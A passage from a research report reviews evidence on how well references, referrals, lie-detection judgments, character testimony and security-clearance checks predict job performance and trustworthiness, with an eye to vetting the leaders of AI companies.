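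Referees also tend to disagree when they rate the same person on a standard form. Mosel and Goheen gathered 2,500 questionnaires on 904 applicants for civil service jobs and correlated different referees' answers about the same person. Four-fifths of the correlations were below 0.40. In a later sample of government printers, the ratings of supervisors and acquaintances correlated at -0.12.

Some disagreement is natural, because a supervisor and a neighbour see different sides of a person. Low correlations between referees also make each extra one more useful. If a single referee's rating has validity r, and any two referees' ratings have a correlation of ρ, the average of k equally good referees has validity:

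r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

With r = 0.15 and ρ = 0.3, three referees reach 0.21 and ten reach 0.25. No number of them would get past 0.27.

Some kinds of referee predict performance better than others. Kornhauser found in 1927 that recommendations from former employers (0.35) and teachers (0.26) predicted college students' academic success, while those from friends, lawyers and ministers had no significant relation to it. In Browning's 1968 study of 2,221 ratings of newly hired teachers, previous supervisors' ratings were the most predictive at 0.23, compared with an average of 0.13 across 11 types of referee. Mosel and Goheen's results in five federal trades were less clear. Acquaintances predicted performance about as well as previous supervisors (0.20 and 0.19), and relatives' ratings correlated weakly and negatively with performance (-0.16). Previous supervisors look like the safest choice,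 and *Automated Online Reference Checks* suggests that they are also harsher than family and friends.

Readers may also be paying attention to the wrong features of a letter. In 1983, Knouse showed personnel managers different versions of a recommendation, and they were more willing to hire the candidate when the letter contained specific examples. The examples also softened the effect of an unfavourable remark. Knouse did not test whether candidates with such letters perform better. An example is useful if the vetter can check it, but a writer who wants to persuade can easily supply one that nobody will check.

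Language models probably make this worse. They can turn a lukewarm opinion into a fluent, detailed letter in seconds, so readers can now infer less from how much effort a letter seems to have taken. Questioning the writer by phone avoids most of this problem.

### Structured checks

A structured reference check uses the same job-related questions for every source and scores the answers. Pajo's meta-analysis found that highly structured references consistently predicted better than unstructured ones, which Pajo attributed to less lenient ratings. Structured interviews also predict better than unstructured ones, with revised validities of 0.42 and 0.19.

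Early researchers tried to counter leniency with forced-choice forms, which make the referee choose between statements that sound equally flattering, only some of which describe people who go on to succeed. Carroll and Nash built such a form from 24 pairs of statements and sent it to clerical workers' former employers. The scores correlated at 0.21 with supervisors' ratings after four months. The correlation rose to 0.47 with rules for setting aside the less predictable cases, which removed 31% of one group, and it reached 0.56 with only the 12 best items. They worked out these refinements after seeing their data, so the higher figures are probably inflated.

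Two navy studies show how unstable such results can be. In 1965, Rhea and colleagues compared a forced-choice form with an ordinary checklist for junior officers. The checklist did much better, with all 42 of its correlations significant, compared with 17 of 36 for the forced-choice form. A year later, Rhea repeated the comparison with officer candidates, and the forced-choice form did better, with an average validity of 0.20 compared with 0.10 for the checklist.

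Pajo tried a gentler approach, a lopsided rating scale on which most of the options were positive, so that a rater could express a reservation without seeming to condemn anyone. Participants in an experiment read a description of a teacher and rated the teacher on this scale, a conventional scale or an open-ended form. The lopsided scale produced the least lenient ratings, though participants who liked the teacher were still more lenient than those who felt neutral or hostile. Whether the rating was supposedly for a reference or an internal appraisal made no significant difference, but no participant was rating a real friend whose job depended on the answer.

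Studies of actual hiring give structured reference checks some support. OPM cites a 2004 study in which Taylor, Pajo and colleagues validated a structured telephone check, and says adding structure can greatly improve validity. It recommends basing the questions on an analysis of the job and speaking to at least three people for about 20 minutes each.

Hedricks, Robie and Oswald (2013), in *Web-based Multisource Reference Checking*, studied an online questionnaire that several referees completed for each job candidate. Ratings from different referees agreed acceptably well, unlike those in Mosel and Goheen's samples. The scores predicted which hires would later leave involuntarily, but not which would leave by choice. An older study of telephone checks by Bartlett and Goldstein at a large technical organisation found the same pattern. The check correlated at 0.27 with involuntary departures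 and at 0.07 with all departures. The 0.27 is better than it looks, because so few people left involuntarily that the correlation could not have exceeded 0.38.

These results make sense because someone who leaves for a better offer may be an excellent employee. An employer who dismisses someone has usually seen a problem, and a former supervisor may have seen the same problem.

Companies that sell online reference checks benefit from favourable findings. *Automated Online Reference Checks* used data from Reference Hunter, a product of The Hire Talent. The paper concluded that such tools effectively reduce sex bias in references, although it had no unstructured references for comparison. It also did not follow up the people hired, so its data cannot show whether the ratings predicted anything.

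Structure also doesn't stop candidates from choosing their own referees. Users of Reference Hunter ask candidates to supply the names, so structure probably helps most when the vetter also helps choose who answers.

### Performance is not honesty

None of these studies compared references with later fraud, theft or lying. In ordinary workplaces, the closest outcome is dismissal. But employers also dismiss people for poor work and absence, and dishonest people who aren't caught keep their jobs. A reference check could therefore predict dismissal quite well by picking out people who are often late, even if it didn't identify dishonest ones.

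One study did include conduct in its outcome. Jones and Harrison compared headteachers' reports on Royal Navy officer cadets with the cadets' training results, which combined exam marks with an assessment of leadership and conduct. After a correction for range restriction, the sum of seven ratings by the headteacher correlated at 0.36 with the combined training result, which is good for this literature. Jones and Harrison thought that headteachers were used to judging pupils and felt less pressure than other referees to be kind. Pajo doubts that busy headteachers observed their pupils closely. The outcome also mixes conduct with leadership and exam marks, and a cadet under constant observation has little chance to abuse power.

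Mosel and Goheen's questionnaire also gives slight evidence that questions about character are worth asking. Ratings of character and reputation predicted job performance slightly better than ratings of occupational ability did. But performance was measured by a supervisor's opinion of the person's work, and none of the ratings predicted it well.

Some methods predict performance but not misconduct. Sackett and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues, which found that cognitive ability was strongly related to how well people did their tasks but almost unrelated to counterproductive work behaviour, meaning theft, fraud, sabotage and similar harm by employees. References might predict misconduct better, since a former colleague may have seen dishonesty that no ability test would detect. They might also do worse, because people hide misconduct, but not good work,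 from colleagues.

Suppose, generously, that references predicted trustworthiness as well as they predict performance, for which the standard estimate of validity is 0.26, and that 1 in 10 candidates is untrustworthy. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a reference score in the top half would raise the vetter's confidence that a candidate is trustworthy from 90% to about 94%. A score in the lowest tenth would reduce it to about 80%, which would be a good reason to investigate further, though most candidates with such poor references would still be trustworthy.

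The subjects of this research were mostly clerks, tradespeople, teachers, junior officers and students. Their supervisors had watched them work and were generally the most useful referees. A founder who has run a company for most of their career may never have had a supervisor. The closest substitutes are former directors, who saw the founder mainly in meetings, and former deputies, who saw much more but may still depend on the founder's goodwill.

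## Experiments on referrals, lie detection and character testimony

Most studies of references followed people an employer or university had already accepted, and the researchers did not control who vouched for whom. Economists have since run field experiments in which they set the voucher's reward or hired everyone who would work for a low enough wage. Their results are the best evidence that vouching can be useful. Psychologists' experiments on lie detection and character testimony are less encouraging.

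### Finding able and diligent workers

Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, paid 561 men in Kolkata a little more than a typical day's income to solve four puzzles. They then offered each man money to come back with a male friend or relative who would be good at the puzzles. Some were offered a fixed fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees, and others were offered 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or 50 rupees, depending on how well the recruit did. About 72% returned with someone.

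Men offered the larger bonus were 7 percentage points less likely than men on fixed fees to bring a relative, and 8 points more likely to bring a co-worker. On average, their recruits did no better. But men who had done well themselves did find better recruits when offered the larger bonus. Among these men, one who scored a standard deviation (a measure of spread) higher than another brought a recruit who scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher. On fixed fees, the recruits of men who had done well were hardly better than anyone else's.

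Before the recruits started on the puzzles, the researchers told each referrer and his recruit that the referrer would get the full bonus regardless of the recruit's score, so the bonus could affect scores only through the choice of recruit. On average, referrers predicted that their recruits would solve 3.5 of the four puzzles. Able referrers' predictions tracked their recruits' scores, but other referrers' predictions barely did. Age, education, occupation, income and two short cognitive tests did not explain why the able referrers' recruits did better, so an employer with only a CV would probably have missed those recruits.

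Some people evidently know things about their friends that an employer cannot easily see, but they use this knowledge only when they have a reason to. The less able referrers seem to have tried too, since they also switched from referring relatives to referring co-workers, but they couldn't tell who would do well. Giving people a stake in the person they vouch for therefore helps only if they can judge the quality that matters.

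People who vouch with nothing at stake may put their friends' interests first. Beaman and Magruder cite work by Fafchamps and Moradi, who argue that referrals lowered the quality of recruits to the colonial army in Ghana because the people making them acted opportunistically. People who vouch also overlook good candidates. *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, by Beaman, Keleher and Magruder, describes a recruitment drive in Malawi in which men referred few women, although they could find qualified women when the employer asked for them. A candidate can therefore lack anyone to vouch for them because nobody thought of them.

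Diligence is a little closer to trustworthiness than the ability that puzzles test. Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, measured diligence among workers in the Philippines on oDesk, an online job marketplace. They asked experienced workers to refer others, without paying them for it, and invited a random sample of unreferred workers for comparison. They hired everyone from both groups who applied at $3 an hour or less. The job was to visit an airline website every other day for 12 days and answer simple questions. Referred workers handed in work on 76% of the days, even when they knew their referrers would never see the results, compared with about 63% for unreferred workers.

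Four months later, Pallais and Sands offered all these workers a job at what looked like a different company. Nobody had referred them to it and their referrers didn't work there, so they had no friend's reputation to protect. Referred workers again handed in work on 76% of days, compared with about 66% for the others. At the end, 82% of referred workers applied to continue, compared with about 62% of the others. The workers' online profiles did not account for these gaps.

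The gaps are large for an employer hiring hundreds of people, but they are little help in judging any one person. Whether someone had a referral explained just over 1% of the variation in whether they handed in a given day's work, and about 5% of the variation in whether they applied to continue. Those figures correspond to correlations of about 0.11 and 0.21, and the raw average of 0.15 that Pajo found for references falls between them. The 0.11 probably understates the predictive value of referrals slightly, because even a diligent worker misses an occasional day.

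Some referrals were much more informative than others. Workers who handed in more of their own work referred people who did the same, and this still held four months later at the second company. People referred by the least diligent fifth of referrers did worse than workers with no referral at all. Referred workers with closer ties to their referrers also did somewhat better, though at the second company this could have been due to chance. In Safi's model, firms can learn less from close friends than from acquaintances, but that model is about inflated ratings, while Pallais and Sands asked only for names.

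It isn't clear why diligent workers made better referrals. They may have chosen carefully, or diligent people may tend to have diligent friends. If the second explanation is right, the voucher's own record is the useful evidence, and the voucher's opinion adds nothing. None of these experiments tested whether honest people also tend to have honest friends. Honesty may differ from diligence here, because a dishonest person has a good reason to seek out honest friends, while a lazy person gains little from knowing hard workers.

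A simulation by Pallais and Sands suggests that validation studies may underestimate the value of references when employers used those references to decide whom to hire. The simulated employer hires the most promising half of the applicants. If it sees only their profiles, the referred workers it hires submit work 13 percentage points more often than the unreferred ones. If it also knows who has a referral, it hires unreferred workers only when their profiles are excellent, so the gap among those hired shrinks to 3 percentage points. Someone studying only the people hired would conclude that referrals were nearly worthless, even though the employer had made good use of them.

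In a third experiment by Pallais and Sands, workers had to agree on a slogan with a partner through a chat box. Referred workers submitted the same slogan as their partner about 70% of the time when paired with the person who had referred them, but only about a third of the time when paired with a stranger. A colleague can therefore truthfully report that someone is superb to work with when this is partly because the two of them work well together.

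When a board vets a leader, the candidate usually chooses the vouchers, whereas in Kolkata and on oDesk the vouchers chose the candidates. Abel, Burger and Piraino (2020) studied a case more like the board's in *The Value of Reference Letters*. They encouraged 441 young South African job seekers to have a former employer fill in a rating form, and 31% returned one. They then sent 2,050 real job applications on these people's behalf, attaching the form to some of them. Attaching it raised the response rate from 4.2% to 6.7%, and almost all of the benefit went to women.

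The former employers' ratings of literacy and numeracy correlated at 0.37 and 0.30 with the job seekers' test scores, and were still informative after Abel and colleagues controlled for age, education and school grades. This is surprisingly good for letters from hand-picked referees. Perhaps young people with short work histories have only one or two former employers to ask, so they can't be very selective.

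Former employers rated soft skills such as teamwork more generously than hard skills, with averages of 2.6 and 2.3 out of 3. The higher ratings make it harder to tell candidates apart on the qualities closest to character. The job seekers took no test of reliability or honesty, so the study cannot show whether the soft-skill ratings were accurate.

### Picking borrowers and pressing them to repay

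Loan repayment is the outcome closest to trustworthiness in any of these experiments, because it means keeping a commitment when doing so costs money. For *Referrals*, Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015) worked with a South African lender that gave each new borrower a card to pass to a friend. Borrowers received 4,408 cards, friends brought 430 of them to the lender, and 245 of those friends got loans.

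A referrer could help the lender by picking a friend who was likely to repay, or by pressing the friend to repay once the loan had started. Bryan and colleagues separated these effects by changing the terms partway through. They promised half the referrers 100 rand (about $12) if the lender approved the friend, and the other half 100 rand if the friend repaid on time. After approval, they phoned some referrers with an unexpected change. Half of those expecting a bonus for repayment got the money at once, so they no longer had a financial reason to care whether the friend repaid. Half of those with a bonus for approval learned that they would get a second one if the friend repaid.

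The table gives the share of loans the lender eventually wrote off:

| After approval | Referrer chose a friend expecting a bonus for approval | Referrer chose a friend expecting a bonus for repayment |
|---|---|---|
| No money depended on repayment | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| 100 rand depended on repayment | 4.7% | 9.2% |

Comparing the columns shows that referrers who had a reason to choose reliable friends did no better at choosing them than other referrers, and if anything slightly worse. Comparing the rows shows that pressure cut write-offs by about 10 percentage points. Bryan and colleagues doubt that referrers achieved this by passing the 100 rand bonus on to their friends, because it was only about 3% of the average loan. The lender kept the repayment bonus after the experiment ended.

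Referrers seem to have tried to pick well. Those offered a bonus for repayment chose fewer relatives and more colleagues and fellow churchgoers, much as the men in Kolkata had done. Either they couldn't tell who would repay, or they knew only what the lender had already learned from its credit checks. The lender approved 55% of referred applicants and 23% of walk-in applicants, so referrals brought in people with better credit records.

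The finding on picking is weak, though, because about 240 loans are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. People also default because they lose a job or fall ill, which a friend may not foresee and which has nothing to do with honesty. So the experiment gives no evidence that vouchers can identify people who keep commitments, but it doesn't show that they can't.

The evidence on pressure is stronger, but it also has an exception. In part of their experiment, Pallais and Sands sent referrers daily reports on their recruits and implied that the recruits' performance would affect the referrers' own chances of promotion. Many referrers apologised for missed days and promised to encourage their recruits. But any improvement over recruits whose referrers got no reports was too small to rule out chance. Pallais and Sands had excluded anyone who had ever worked in the same room as their referrer,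 and it may be harder to pressure someone from a distance.

Where pressure does work, the voucher acts as a kind of guarantor. A voucher who can influence the candidate, and who will lose something if the candidate misbehaves, may make good conduct more likely even if they misjudged the candidate's character. This could matter when a director stays on the board with the person they recommended. It helps less when the voucher is a former colleague who no longer has much influence over the chief executive.

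The four experiments support a limited case for vouching. People can sometimes recognize ability and diligence that a CV doesn't show, especially when they have those qualities themselves. A stake in the result can make them choose more carefully. The one experiment on whether people keep a financial commitment found a benefit from the voucher's influence but none from the voucher's judgment.

### Spotting lies

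A voucher who says that a candidate has never lied to them is relying on their own ability to notice lies, and so is a director who leaves an interview convinced that the candidate was honest. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined research from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies.

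People believe 61% of truths and 53% of lies, so an impression of honesty has a likelihood ratio of only 1.15. Suppose a vetter is 90% sure that a candidate's answer is true before watching the candidate give it. An impression of honesty should raise this to 91%, and an impression of dishonesty should lower it to 88%. Five interviewers who all believed the candidate could raise it to 95% if their judgments were independent. But they would all be watching the same candidate give the same answer, and a candidate who can fool one of them can probably fool the rest.

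Choosing better interviewers is of limited help because people barely differ in their ability to detect lies, as Hartwig and Bond (2011) note in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* Police officers, judges and psychologists do about as well as students, and confident people are no more accurate than hesitant ones. Hartwig and Bond conclude that lies are hard to detect mainly because liars behave so much like people telling the truth. Many people also look for the wrong signs. For example, Levine (2018) observes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact.

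In most of these studies, strangers watched recordings of students who had lied about an opinion or about something they had seen. The liars had little to lose, and the judges had nothing to check the statements against. Higher stakes might make liars more nervous, but company leaders have usually had a lot of practice speaking under pressure. A vetter's main advantage over the judges in these experiments is that they can compare a person's answers with documents and with what other people say.

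### What acquaintances know and what they miss

A voucher who has known someone for years should be able to judge them better than a person who watches a short recording. In *An Other Perspective on Personality*, Connelly and Ones (2010) combined data on more than 44,000 people whose personalities others had rated. These ratings predicted job performance and academic achievement substantially better than self-ratings did. This supports asking people who know a candidate, and it may explain why a former supervisor's view can add to an interview.

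Accuracy depended on the relationship and the trait. Seeing someone often helped a little, but large gains required a close relationship. Closeness helped most with traits that are hard to see from outside, such as emotional stability, and very little with traits on which people strongly prefer one end of the scale, such as agreeableness, which covers kindness and cooperation. Closeness might help people judge honesty, because honesty is hard to see, or it might hardly help, because nearly everyone wants to think their friends are honest.

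Connelly and Ones drew on a theory by the psychologist David Funder to explain the difference. For an observer to judge a trait correctly, the person must do something that reveals it, and the observer must be in a position to see it, notice it, and interpret it correctly. Sociability meets all four conditions at almost any dinner, because the person talks to strangers or avoids them, everyone at the table can see which, and there is little to misinterpret.

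Real tests of honesty under temptation are rare, and friends seldom witness them. A friend who is present when someone gives false figures may not know they are false, and one who does know may assume it was a mistake because the person has always been decent to them. Each lie the friend believes also makes their evidence less reliable, because they count it as another example of honesty.

People also let one good quality in a person influence how they judge that person's other qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), Edward Thorndike reported that military officers could not separately judge the qualities of the men they rated. Officers who rated a man higher for physique also tended to rate him higher for character, and Thorndike thought this correlation was too strong to be explained by the men's real qualities.

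Success can also produce a halo. For *Attribution of the "Causes" of Performance* (1975), Barry Staw had groups of students forecast a company's results and then told them, at random, that they had done well or badly. Those told they had done well described their groups as more cohesive and more open to ideas. They had seen for themselves how their group worked, but made-up feedback still changed what they remembered. Colleagues of a chief executive whose company has grown a hundredfold have a much stronger reason to remember the early days kindly.

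Neither experiment measured honesty. The closest evidence comes from Hartwig and Bond, who found a correlation of 0.59 between how incompetent speakers seemed and how often people judged them to be lying. People therefore tend to believe speakers who seem competent. This does limited harm in most jobs, but nearly all the people who lead AI companies have impressed others with their competence, so the people who vouch for them and the people who vet them will tend to judge them honest whether or not they are.

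### How listeners use character testimony

An endorsement can also mislead because listeners give it the wrong weight. Criminal trials offer a useful comparison because the defendant chooses the character witnesses and the prosecutor may question them. In American federal courts, the prosecutor may ask them about specific bad acts by the defendant. The jury is supposed to use the question only to judge how much the witness knows, not as evidence that the defendant is a bad person.

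*How Jurors Use and Misuse Character Evidence* (Hunt and Budesheim, 2004) reports two experiments with mock jurors. Positive testimony about the defendant's character did not affect their judgments of guilt. When the prosecutor cross-examined the character witness, jurors judged the defendant more harshly than when no character witness had testified.

Ignoring the praise was reasonable, since almost any defendant can find somebody to speak well of them. The backlash may be reasonable too, although it breaks the legal rule. If praise has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and the cross-examination reveals a bad act, a juror who hears both should think less of the defendant than one who hears neither. The danger is that jurors will treat a question as proof, when a prosecutor who asks whether a witness has heard about an old arrest has not shown that the defendant did anything wrong.

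A vetter is not bound by the jury's rule and can also learn from the witness's answer. If the witness had never heard of the incident, they know less about the candidate than their praise suggested. If they had heard of it and still think highly of the candidate, they may have an explanation that the vetter can check, or they may have low standards.

Listeners outside court seem easier to persuade, perhaps because no opponent questions the person vouching. Pallais and Sands cite an experiment by Horton (2017) in which oDesk itself recommended workers to randomly chosen employers. Those employers became more likely to hire the recommended workers, who did no better than other hires. A recommendation can therefore change a decision without improving it, though this result may only mean that the recommendations were about as good as the employers' own judgment.

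The South African employers used letters quite well on the whole. Among applicants with a letter, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the aptitude test were 2.6 percentage points more likely to get a response, compared with only 0.6 points among applicants without one. Employers also responded more often as ratings rose, but responses dropped sharply once ratings were nearly perfect, apparently because employers found such letters too good to be true. But the applicants with perfect ratings, about 11% of those who returned a letter, did best on the test.

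So listeners can err in either direction when they discount praise. The students in the urn experiment by Farina and colleagues discounted selected evidence too little. The South African employers discounted reference letters too much, since these applicants probably had few writers to choose from. Their suspicion would have been more justified for a famous founder, who would have many.

### How far the results transfer

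Pallais and Sands argue that their results probably understate how informative referrals are elsewhere, because their referrals were informative even though the referrers had little reason to protect their reputation with an employer they might never work for again. An established director has far more reputation to lose than a worker in Manila who does a friend a favour, but may also have far more to gain, in shares, fees or access. The director's vouching could therefore be either more or less informative.

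The experiments were also short. Pallais and Sands followed workers for 12 days at one company and five days at the other, and the South African loans lasted about ten months on average. A leader might keep every promise for several years and then break the most important one when a rival is about to release a better model. The researchers could also see the results. The lender knew exactly who had failed to pay, and oDesk's software could take six screenshots an hour, so none of these experiments could measure how people behave when nobody is watching.

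The workers and borrowers also had no power over the people who vouched for them, whereas a chief executive can promote a deputy, fund a former colleague's start-up or make life difficult for a critic. The experiments varied what the voucher stood to gain and, to some extent, what the voucher could know. They provide much less evidence on the other two things that determine an endorsement's weight, which are how the candidate chose the vouchers and whether the vouchers judged independently.

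Perhaps the most important difference is that nobody in these studies had spent years building a reputation among influential people. The oDesk workers were doing data entry at home when a friend gave their names to a company they had never heard of. A founder can choose early on which investors, officials and journalists to impress, and can be scrupulously honest with all of them. Cases such as Musk v. Altman, in which colleagues testified under oath about how a leader had treated them, involve people and stakes of the relevant kind, but each is a single case with no control group.

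## What security clearance vetting shows about character references

Before the US government lets someone see classified information, it checks whether they are loyal, reliable and hard to blackmail, partly by interviewing people who know them. Researchers have read thousands of the resulting files to find out which sources revealed problems. Investigators interview both people the candidate names and people they find on their own, so the files also show how much it matters who chooses the references.

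### How the government decides

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs most security clearance investigations. A candidate first completes a questionnaire, the SF-86, about matters such as past homes, jobs, debts, arrests and foreign contacts, and lists three people who know them well. According to DCSA's *SF 86 Guide* (2021), these should be people the candidate socializes with, not relatives, and between them they should have known the candidate for all of the last seven years.

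Investigators then compare the answers with other evidence. DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process* mentions searches at courts, police forces, employers, schools and creditors, and conversations with friends, co-workers, landlords, relatives and neighbours. For top secret clearances, the standard in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) includes interviews with supervisors or co-workers from every job of six months or more in the past seven years. It also requires four references. At least two must be developed references, whom investigators often find by asking one acquaintance to name another.

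References take part voluntarily, and they may contribute very little. *What Investigators Actually Ask Your SF-86 References*, a guide for job seekers, describes a nine-item written form that should take about five minutes to complete. The candidate can ask to see the reply and learn who wrote it. Exemptions from disclosure often apply, but a reference cannot count on confidentiality.

An official called an adjudicator then decides the case under the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD 4. Its thirteen guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Each guideline lists conduct that may disqualify a candidate and conditions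 that may mitigate it. The adjudicator considers nine factors, including how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the candidate was at the time, and how likely the candidate is to repeat it.

Adjudicators must also apply the whole-person concept, which means weighing all reliable information about a candidate, favourable and unfavourable. Any remaining doubt counts against the candidate. A company board has no such rule and may find it awkward to reject an impressive candidate because of doubt alone.

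If the Defense Department intends to refuse or withdraw a clearance, it sends a statement of reasons. Many applicants can then ask for a hearing before a judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) and bring letters and witnesses. The judge cannot compel a witness to appear, according to *DOHA Hearings*, another guide for job seekers.

In a case before the Department of Defense (2016), a retired senior officer presented witnesses and letters from the highest levels of the government, the military, the intelligence community and the private sector. The department alleged that he had given a speech without following an approval process and had repeatedly acted against legal advice about jobs after his retirement. His supporters, however eminent, could rebut those allegations only if they knew what he had submitted for approval or what the lawyers had told him.

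### What references can and cannot excuse

Most of the mitigating conditions are checkable facts. Candidates with unpaid debts can show that illness or job loss caused the debts and that they acted responsibly, or they can produce evidence of repayments. Candidates who left a fact off a form can show that they corrected the omission before anyone confronted them with it. A good reputation is not among the mitigating conditions for debts, foreign ties or dishonesty.

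A reference can still help as a witness to specific facts. For example, a former manager could confirm that the candidate lost a job before their debts began, or that the candidate admitted a mistake nobody else had noticed. General praise can also count in an assessment of the whole person, but published decisions suggest that it rarely outweighs a documented problem.

In a 2026 appeal to DOHA, an applicant argued that the judge had neglected his openness with his superiors, his performance evaluation and several letters of reference. The Appeal Board rejected this argument because some mitigating evidence does not oblige a judge to grant a clearance, and disagreeing with how the judge weighed the evidence does not show that the judge made an error.

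In a 2025 appeal to DOHA, a man with many unpaid debts pointed to his military service and otherwise clean record. The judge had found that he let the debts drop off his credit reports without dealing with them, and that he had no evidence of keeping his promise to pay. The Board was again not persuaded. ClearanceJobs Blog's *Security Clearance Denial* describes a woman with 14 debts in collection who had good references from her employer and acquaintances. She maintained that her financial difficulties did not reflect her character, but the judge ruled that the references did not resolve the financial concern.

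When the allegation is dishonesty, the candidate's own statements may be the main evidence. In another case that reached DOHA on appeal, an applicant had reported in 2020 that he left a company because his contract ended. In 2022 he disclosed that the company had fired him, but maintained that this was wrongful retaliation for reporting discrimination. A friend's praise would not have reconciled the two statements. The judge examined his credibility at length and found that the conditions for deliberate falsification applied.

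These decisions do not show that letters are worthless. The Appeal Board mostly sees cases that applicants lost, and it largely lets the judge decide how to weigh the evidence, so a close case that an applicant won because of letters would usually not be appealed. The decisions also cannot show whether the judges were right, because nobody can observe how an applicant who was denied a clearance would have handled secrets.

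### Which sources find problems

PERSEREC, the Pentagon's research centre for personnel security, has studied which sources reveal adverse information about candidates. Its report *SSBI Source Yield* (Carney, 1996) analysed 1,028 investigations by four agencies. Every candidate was at least 28, had never been investigated before, and had at least one known issue, such as debts, heavy drinking or foreign contacts. Experienced adjudicators recorded which sources had provided information about these issues.

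The candidates themselves were by far the most useful source. They revealed the issue in 81% of cases, either on the questionnaire or in an interview. The table shows what other sources contributed, as a share of the cases in which investigators used them:

| Source | Gave information about an issue | Gave information the candidate had not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Former spouses | 62% | 12.3% |
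| Financial records | 29% | 7.2% |
| Supervisors and co-workers | 24% | 5.6% |
| Developed references | 18% | 4.2% |
| Employment records | 14% | 3.8% |
| Local police and court records | 30% | 3.3% |
| Listed references | 15% | 3.2% |
| Neighbours | 10% | 2.3% |
| Education records | 1% | 0% |

Candidates are probably this frank because they know investigators will check their answers and lying can itself lose them the clearance. They still played down what they admitted. When Carney looked more closely at cases that ended in a denial or resignation, the candidate's account of how serious the issue was matched other sources' accounts only 6.7% of the time.

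Developed references did only slightly better than listed ones. In 40 of 963 cases, they supplied something the candidate had not disclosed, compared with 30 of 928 for listed references, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One reason may be that developed references often belong to the same social circle as the people on the candidate's list, and may like the candidate just as much.

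The earlier *Personnel Security Survey* (DCI Security Committee, 1980) found a much larger gap. It covered 5,204 investigations by US intelligence and other agencies, 1,261 of which turned up adverse information. The committee scored each kind of source by dividing that source's share of the adverse findings by its share of all the checks, so an average source would score 1. Listed references scored 0.45 and developed references 1.96. For findings that came from only one source, the scores were 0.07 and 1.92, so listed references were hardly ever the only people to reveal a problem.

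The 1980 survey may exaggerate the gap. Investigators extended their inquiries whenever they found something worrying, so they probably sought more developed sources in the cases where there was most to find. Every case in the 1996 sample had a known issue, so that comparison is probably fairer. Together, the studies suggest that finding references independently is worthwhile but doesn't replace checking records and speaking to people who worked with the candidate.

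We can use the same figures to estimate how reassuring it is when references report nothing bad. Listed references were silent about the issue in 85% of the 1996 cases. If we assume, generously, that references never criticize a candidate who has no such issue, their silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.85, or about 1.2. This raises a vetter's confidence that the candidate has no serious issue from 90% to 91%. If the developed references are also silent, and their silence is independent, that confidence rises to about 93%.

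Those calculations include issues that candidates had admitted, but references do not seem much better at exposing concealed ones. In 187 cases, the candidate did not reveal the issue. The 30 and 40 cases above suggest that listed references caught roughly one in six of these concealed issues, and developed references roughly one in five. The true rates could be lower, because the sample contains only issues that some source eventually revealed.

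References contribute even less when the government reinvestigates people who already have a clearance. In 2001, PERSEREC's researchers reviewed 4,721 reinvestigations. The questionnaire, the interview with the clearance holder and the credit report together identified between 87% and 95% of cases with relevant issues, depending on the agency. The researchers therefore proposed skipping references and neighbours unless another source had raised a concern.

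Kramer, Crawford and Richmond (2005), in *Implementation of a Two-Phase SSBI-PR at DSS*, tested this proposal to skip references and neighbours in reinvestigations that raised no other concerns. Investigators at the Defense Security Service went back to these sources in 391 randomly selected cases where the agency had skipped them. They found nothing relevant in 387 cases and only relatively minor information in the other four. Skipping these sources reduced the resources needed for reinvestigations by about 22%. The president had already approved the change in December 2004, and OPM offered agencies the shorter reinvestigation from October 2005.

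This is the strongest evidence in the clearance system against relying on references, but it concerns people who had passed an earlier investigation and then held a clearance for years. The shorter reinvestigation also used the other standard sources. The evidence therefore does not show that asking people who know a candidate is useless, and the 1996 figures suggest that colleagues are more useful than friends.

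The studies' results also depend on the types of issue in the cases. In 28% of the 1996 cases, the first issue listed was financial, and a credit report is bound to reveal financial problems more reliably than a friend would. Only 12% fell under personal conduct, the category that includes dishonesty. A board worried about deception at work should probably expect less from credit reports than these studies imply, and more from former deputies and finance staff. The studies also did not measure whether favourable testimony helped adjudicators recognize trustworthy people.

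### What colleagues noticed about three spies

The clearance system's worst failures involved people who had passed its checks and kept their employers' trust for years. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to the Soviet Union and then Russia from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house, and a colleague reported his unexplained wealth in 1989, but the CIA was slow to examine his finances.

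Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until 2001 while working at the FBI, which never gave him a polygraph test. Many colleagues knew him as a devout Catholic and a fierce anti-communist, so they could have given him sincere references. A relative who also worked for the FBI raised concerns about him in 1990, but the bureau did not pursue them. It later spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer for Hanssen's crimes.

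Ana Montes, a leading analyst of Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba from 1985 to 2001. She won awards for her work and passed a polygraph in 1994. In 1996 a colleague told a security official that she might be under Cuban influence. The official interviewed her but found too little to act on. He returned to the report four years later, when the FBI was searching for an unidentified Cuban agent.

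In all three cases, somebody who knew the spy noticed something wrong. The agencies' main failure was not following up on the warnings by examining bank records or comparing travel with intelligence reports. The spies' success at work and apparent strength of belief also protected them, much as a founder's results can protect a founder.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Security officials hear many suspicions about innocent people, and the innocent CIA officer's experience shows how damaging one can be. Three famous spy cases also cannot show how often vetting fails. Still, even before Hanssen and Montes were arrested, the Moynihan Commission, which reviewed government secrecy in the 1990s, wrote that high-profile espionage arrests had reduced confidence in the system. The commission wanted managers to take more responsibility for security instead of leaving it to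 a separate vetting process.

### Why weak tests flag mostly innocent people

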